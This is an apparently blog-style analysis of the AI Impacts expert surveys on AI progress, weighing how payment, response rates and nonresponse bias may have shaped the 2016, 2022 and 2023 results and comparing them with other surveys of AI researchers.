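| Finishers as a share of those invited | Not reported | 12.5% | 14.4% |
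| Payment | $250 to every tenth person | Undocumented | $50 each |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Gave it at least 10% | Not reported | 48% | 38% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the 2016 round, mentions only "a financial reward for completing the survey". The questionnaire's closing page, preserved in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, states that the team was sending $250 to every tenth person. That averages $25 each for about 12 minutes' work, or roughly $8,800 in total. The paper doesn't list the reward among its measures against nonresponse bias, which were a short questionnaire, confidentiality, and an invitation that left out the survey's content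 and goals.

Neither AI Impacts' account of its 2022 method nor the opening and closing pages of the questionnaire mention payment. The closing page is almost the same as in 2016, but without the sentence about the $250. The team may have dropped the reward or moved the offer to the invitation emails. The $100 trial probably took place that year, which suggests that some people did get an offer, and Grace has since written that the team experimented over the years with how much to pay. It is unclear how many people the team offered money to in 2022, or how much it offered.

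### Which round did best

The response rate fell from 21.5% in 2016 to 17.3% in 2022 and 15.0% in 2023. These rates include people who answered only part of the survey, and far more people stopped partway in 2022 than in 2023. The response rate for completed surveys rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 14.4% in 2023.

The rates may also have different bases. The 2023 rate excludes 1,607 emails that bounced or failed, and AI Impacts doesn't specify whether its figure of 4,271 for 2022 excludes such emails too. If that figure includes them, the 2023 rates should be calculated from all 20,066 addresses, which gives 13.8% for respondents and 13.2% for finishers. The 2022 survey would still have the higher rate for respondents, and the 2023 survey the higher rate for finishers.

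The 2016 round is harder to compare with the others. The paper reports 352 respondents, a rate of 21.5%, but its comparison of respondents with nonrespondents includes 406, which would make the rate 25%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the 352 excludes people who answered very little, in which case 21.5% is closer to a completion rate and 2016 did much better than either later round.

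Most people invited in 2023 also had only nine days to answer, while the earlier surveys stayed open for seven or eight weeks. Anyone travelling or facing a deadline during that time could easily have missed the survey. Keeping it open longer would probably have raised the response rate a little.

In the randomised pilot in 2023, offering payment raised the response rate among people invited in the same week with the same emails. The falling response rate therefore isn't evidence that payment puts people off.

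Payment may also have helped with completion, since people who expect $50 have a reason to finish. But AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, and in 2022 it gave a slightly longer survey to people who had taken part before. The 2023 figures exclude people who opened the survey and answered nothing. The 2022 figures may include some, but this probably explains little of the difference in completion, because the team had forecasts from at least 711 of that year's 738 respondents.

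### Why the results can't be credited to payment

The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. We would expect this if the $50 payment had brought in less worried researchers. The fall is too large to be chance, since its margin of error is about 4.5 points.

However, some of the difference could come from the higher completion rate in 2023. Only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered the question about good and bad outcomes, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. Suppose that AI Impacts meant everyone to see the question in 2022, as it did in 2023, and that 30% of the 179 people who didn't answer would have given at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The 2022 figure would then have been 44% instead of 48%. It would have fallen to 38% only if about 7% of them had given that answer, which is hard to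 believe. If the $50 payment kept people from dropping out partway through in 2023, it may have reduced bias that way, even if it didn't affect who replied in the first place.

Another result does not fit well with the idea that payment brought in researchers who were unworried about AI. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents in 2022 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 70% in 2023. If the new respondents were much less concerned about AI, this share should have fallen. The evidence is not conclusive, because only 263 people answered the question in 2022, so chance could hide a fall of a few points. The big increase came earlier, from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022.

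Events between the last two rounds may also have changed researchers' estimates of the danger. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two open letters about AI safety got a lot of attention in 2023, and governments began to discuss regulation. It isn't obvious whether these events would raise or lower the estimates, because some researchers may have become more alarmed, while others may have used the new systems and found them less frightening than they had imagined.

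For the HLMI forecast, these events are a much better explanation than payment. The forecast hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier within about a year. A change in who responded could explain this only if the new respondents differed enormously from the old ones. The largest demographic gap that Grace and colleagues report for 2023, between people who studied in Asia and everyone else, is 11 years, so even a sample made up entirely of people who studied in Asia wouldn't account for the shift. Respondents in 2023 also expected 21 of 32 specific tasks earlier than respondents in 2022 did, which makes sense if they had just watched AI improve quickly.

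The FAOL forecast is more erratic. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI forecast stayed about the same, and then moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, so at least one of these forecasts must depend heavily on how people interpret the question. The effect of a $50 payment would be hard to detect in such a forecast.

Adding four venues in 2023 probably mattered least. Their authors gave almost the same HLMI forecast as the NeurIPS and ICML authors, and their FAOL forecast differed by about six years, much less than the 48-year fall in that forecast.

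The 2016 results don't suggest that payment had a simple effect either. The mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 9% in both 2016 and 2023, even though the 2016 survey offered a different reward and had a higher response rate. In 2022, the mean was 14%. That could be because AI Impacts paid fewer people that year, because more people dropped out, or because researchers were more worried. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

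### Asking the same people again

Surveying the same people twice can distinguish a change of mind from a change of sample. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues did this in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), contacting all 352 respondents from 2016. Among the 49 people whose HLMI forecasts they could match across the two surveys, the group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change wasn't statistically significant. Over the same period, the forecast from separate samples of authors moved only from 2058 to 2060. The 2016 figure is 2058 rather than 2061 because Zhang and colleagues recalculated it with a different method.

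Of the 2016 respondents, 24% answered again in 2019, compared with 20% of the 2,652 authors in the main 2019 sample. People who had already answered a similar survey were therefore only slightly more likely to respond.

If worry about AI strongly determined who responds, the 2016 respondents should have answered again in 2019 at a much higher rate than they did. If 40% of them were concerned, as in 2023, and their opinions and habits lasted until 2019, a selection ratio of 6 would mean that about 40% of them answered again. A ratio of 3 would mean about 26%, which is close to what happened.

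This counts against a very large selection ratio but can't distinguish a ratio of 3 from one of 1.5. It also isn't strong evidence, because some of the email addresses had probably stopped working and some people won't take nearly the same survey twice. Either would make the 2016 respondents look less keen to respond than they were.

### The same people missing

The earlier rounds also help test whether the $50 payment caused the shortage of senior and industry researchers among respondents, which the 2023 data don't settle. If it did, the shortage should be smaller in surveys that paid less.

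In 2016, when the reward averaged $25, respondents had been in the field for 8.6 years on average and nonrespondents for 11.1. Respondents also had fewer citations, about 2,700 compared with 4,500. Women made up 5.4% of respondents and 10% of nonrespondents, a wider gap than in 2023. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues called the demographic differences small, which is fair for region but slightly understates the difference in seniority.

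In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that respondents had a lower h-index (a measure of how much researchers publish and how often they are cited) than nonrespondents and were more likely to work in academia. The main text of their paper doesn't mention payment. It looks as if busy or well-paid researchers tend to ignore these surveys whatever the reward, and that offering $50 neither caused nor fixed the problem.

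### Is 15% low?

lilly compared the 15% with the 60% that some medical journals ask for. Grace's comparison is with a 2003 industry white paper by Hamilton, which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys. Larger mailings tended to do worse, and Hamilton's analysis predicted a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. By that standard, 15% is good. Grace and colleagues add that low rates are common in surveys of specialised groups such as scientists.

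I think Hamilton's 10% is too low a standard. A long mailing list doesn't itself lower the response rate. If AI Impacts had sent the same emails and offered the same $50 to a random 1,000 of its 20,066 addresses, it should have got about the same 15%. Large mailings presumably do worse because they tend to be impersonal, or because the organisers know less about the people on the list. AI Impacts worked hard to reach people, so it's fairer to compare its survey with others that did the same. The white paper is also 20 years older than the survey, and people's willingness to answer emails has probably changed since.

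The 60% standard would rule out every ESPAI round and every other large survey of AI researchers discussed here, so it can't help anyone choose between them. There may also be no practical way to get 60% of AI researchers to answer an email, and the alternative to a survey with a 15% response rate is often someone's impression from talking to colleagues.

Neither standard measures bias. In a 2008 article, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva reviewed studies with information about nonrespondents, which allowed the bias to be estimated directly. They found that a survey's response rate only weakly predicts the size of its bias. This weakens the claim that a 15% response rate makes Grace's results worthless, but it also means she can't defend them by pointing out that other surveys get lower rates.

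### Other surveys of AI researchers

The 2019 survey is the most similar to ESPAI. It sampled authors from the same two conferences as the 2016 survey and had nearly the same response rate, 20% (524 of 2,652). As in 2022, this rate somewhat overstates participation, because 214 of the respondents didn't answer the forecasting questions. Part of the sample got a faulty version with some questions missing. After further exclusions, 296 responses were left for the forecasts, or 11% of the people contacted.

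The median for an extremely bad outcome in the survey by Zhang and colleagues was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI. Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is a less demanding definition than ESPAI's. People may find such machines less dangerous than ones that do everything better. The difference in opinion may also be smaller than the medians suggest. When Zhang and colleagues put the five outcomes on a scale from very bad to very good, the average was only slightly more optimistic than in 2016, and that difference could be due to chance. Still, the 2% shows that a similar sample of researchers can produce a median below 5%.

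For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached randomly chosen attendees in person at AI conferences in 2018 and emailed the survey to those who agreed to take it. Of the 406 people who gave an address, half responded and 164 (40%) completed the survey. These rates are higher than ESPAI's but aren't comparable with them, because the 406 don't include people who declined in person.

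Two surveys did much worse than ESPAI:

- In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in computational linguistics. They got answers from 327 people out of a target population of 6,323, or 5%. Of these, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.
- O'Donovan and colleagues' 2025 survey had a response rate of 4%, according to Grace. It was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI, which makes about 4,250 respondents and implies something like 100,000 invitations. Grace says that it used similar methods of recruiting but doesn't appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure nonresponse bias.

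It's unclear how much of the gap between response rates of 4% or 5% and 15% is due to the $50 payment, because Grace's accounts of these surveys don't cover what they paid, and the surveys also differed in whom they invited and how. The 2019 survey had a 20% response rate with no payment mentioned in its main text, so money isn't the only thing that affects response rates.

Some organisers have appealed directly to the people most likely to refuse. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a letter telling researchers that the results would reflect their field's views only if nearly everybody answered, and asking them to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". This appeal costs nothing and is aimed at the sceptics whose absence worries ESPAI's critics, whereas the $50 payment is aimed at everyone. However,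 it draws attention to the controversy, which AI Impacts tries to avoid doing by keeping its invitations vague.

Researchers can also recruit a panel instead of inviting a whole field. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked 88 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), along with experts in AI and other fields, about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%, with a confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%. A panel like this is too small and too carefully recruited to establish what AI researchers in general think.

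The 2024 ESPAI could be more informative than any of these if AI Impacts kept the payment and venues the same as in 2023, because a change in the results would then be easier to attribute to a change in opinion. In 2025, Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon".
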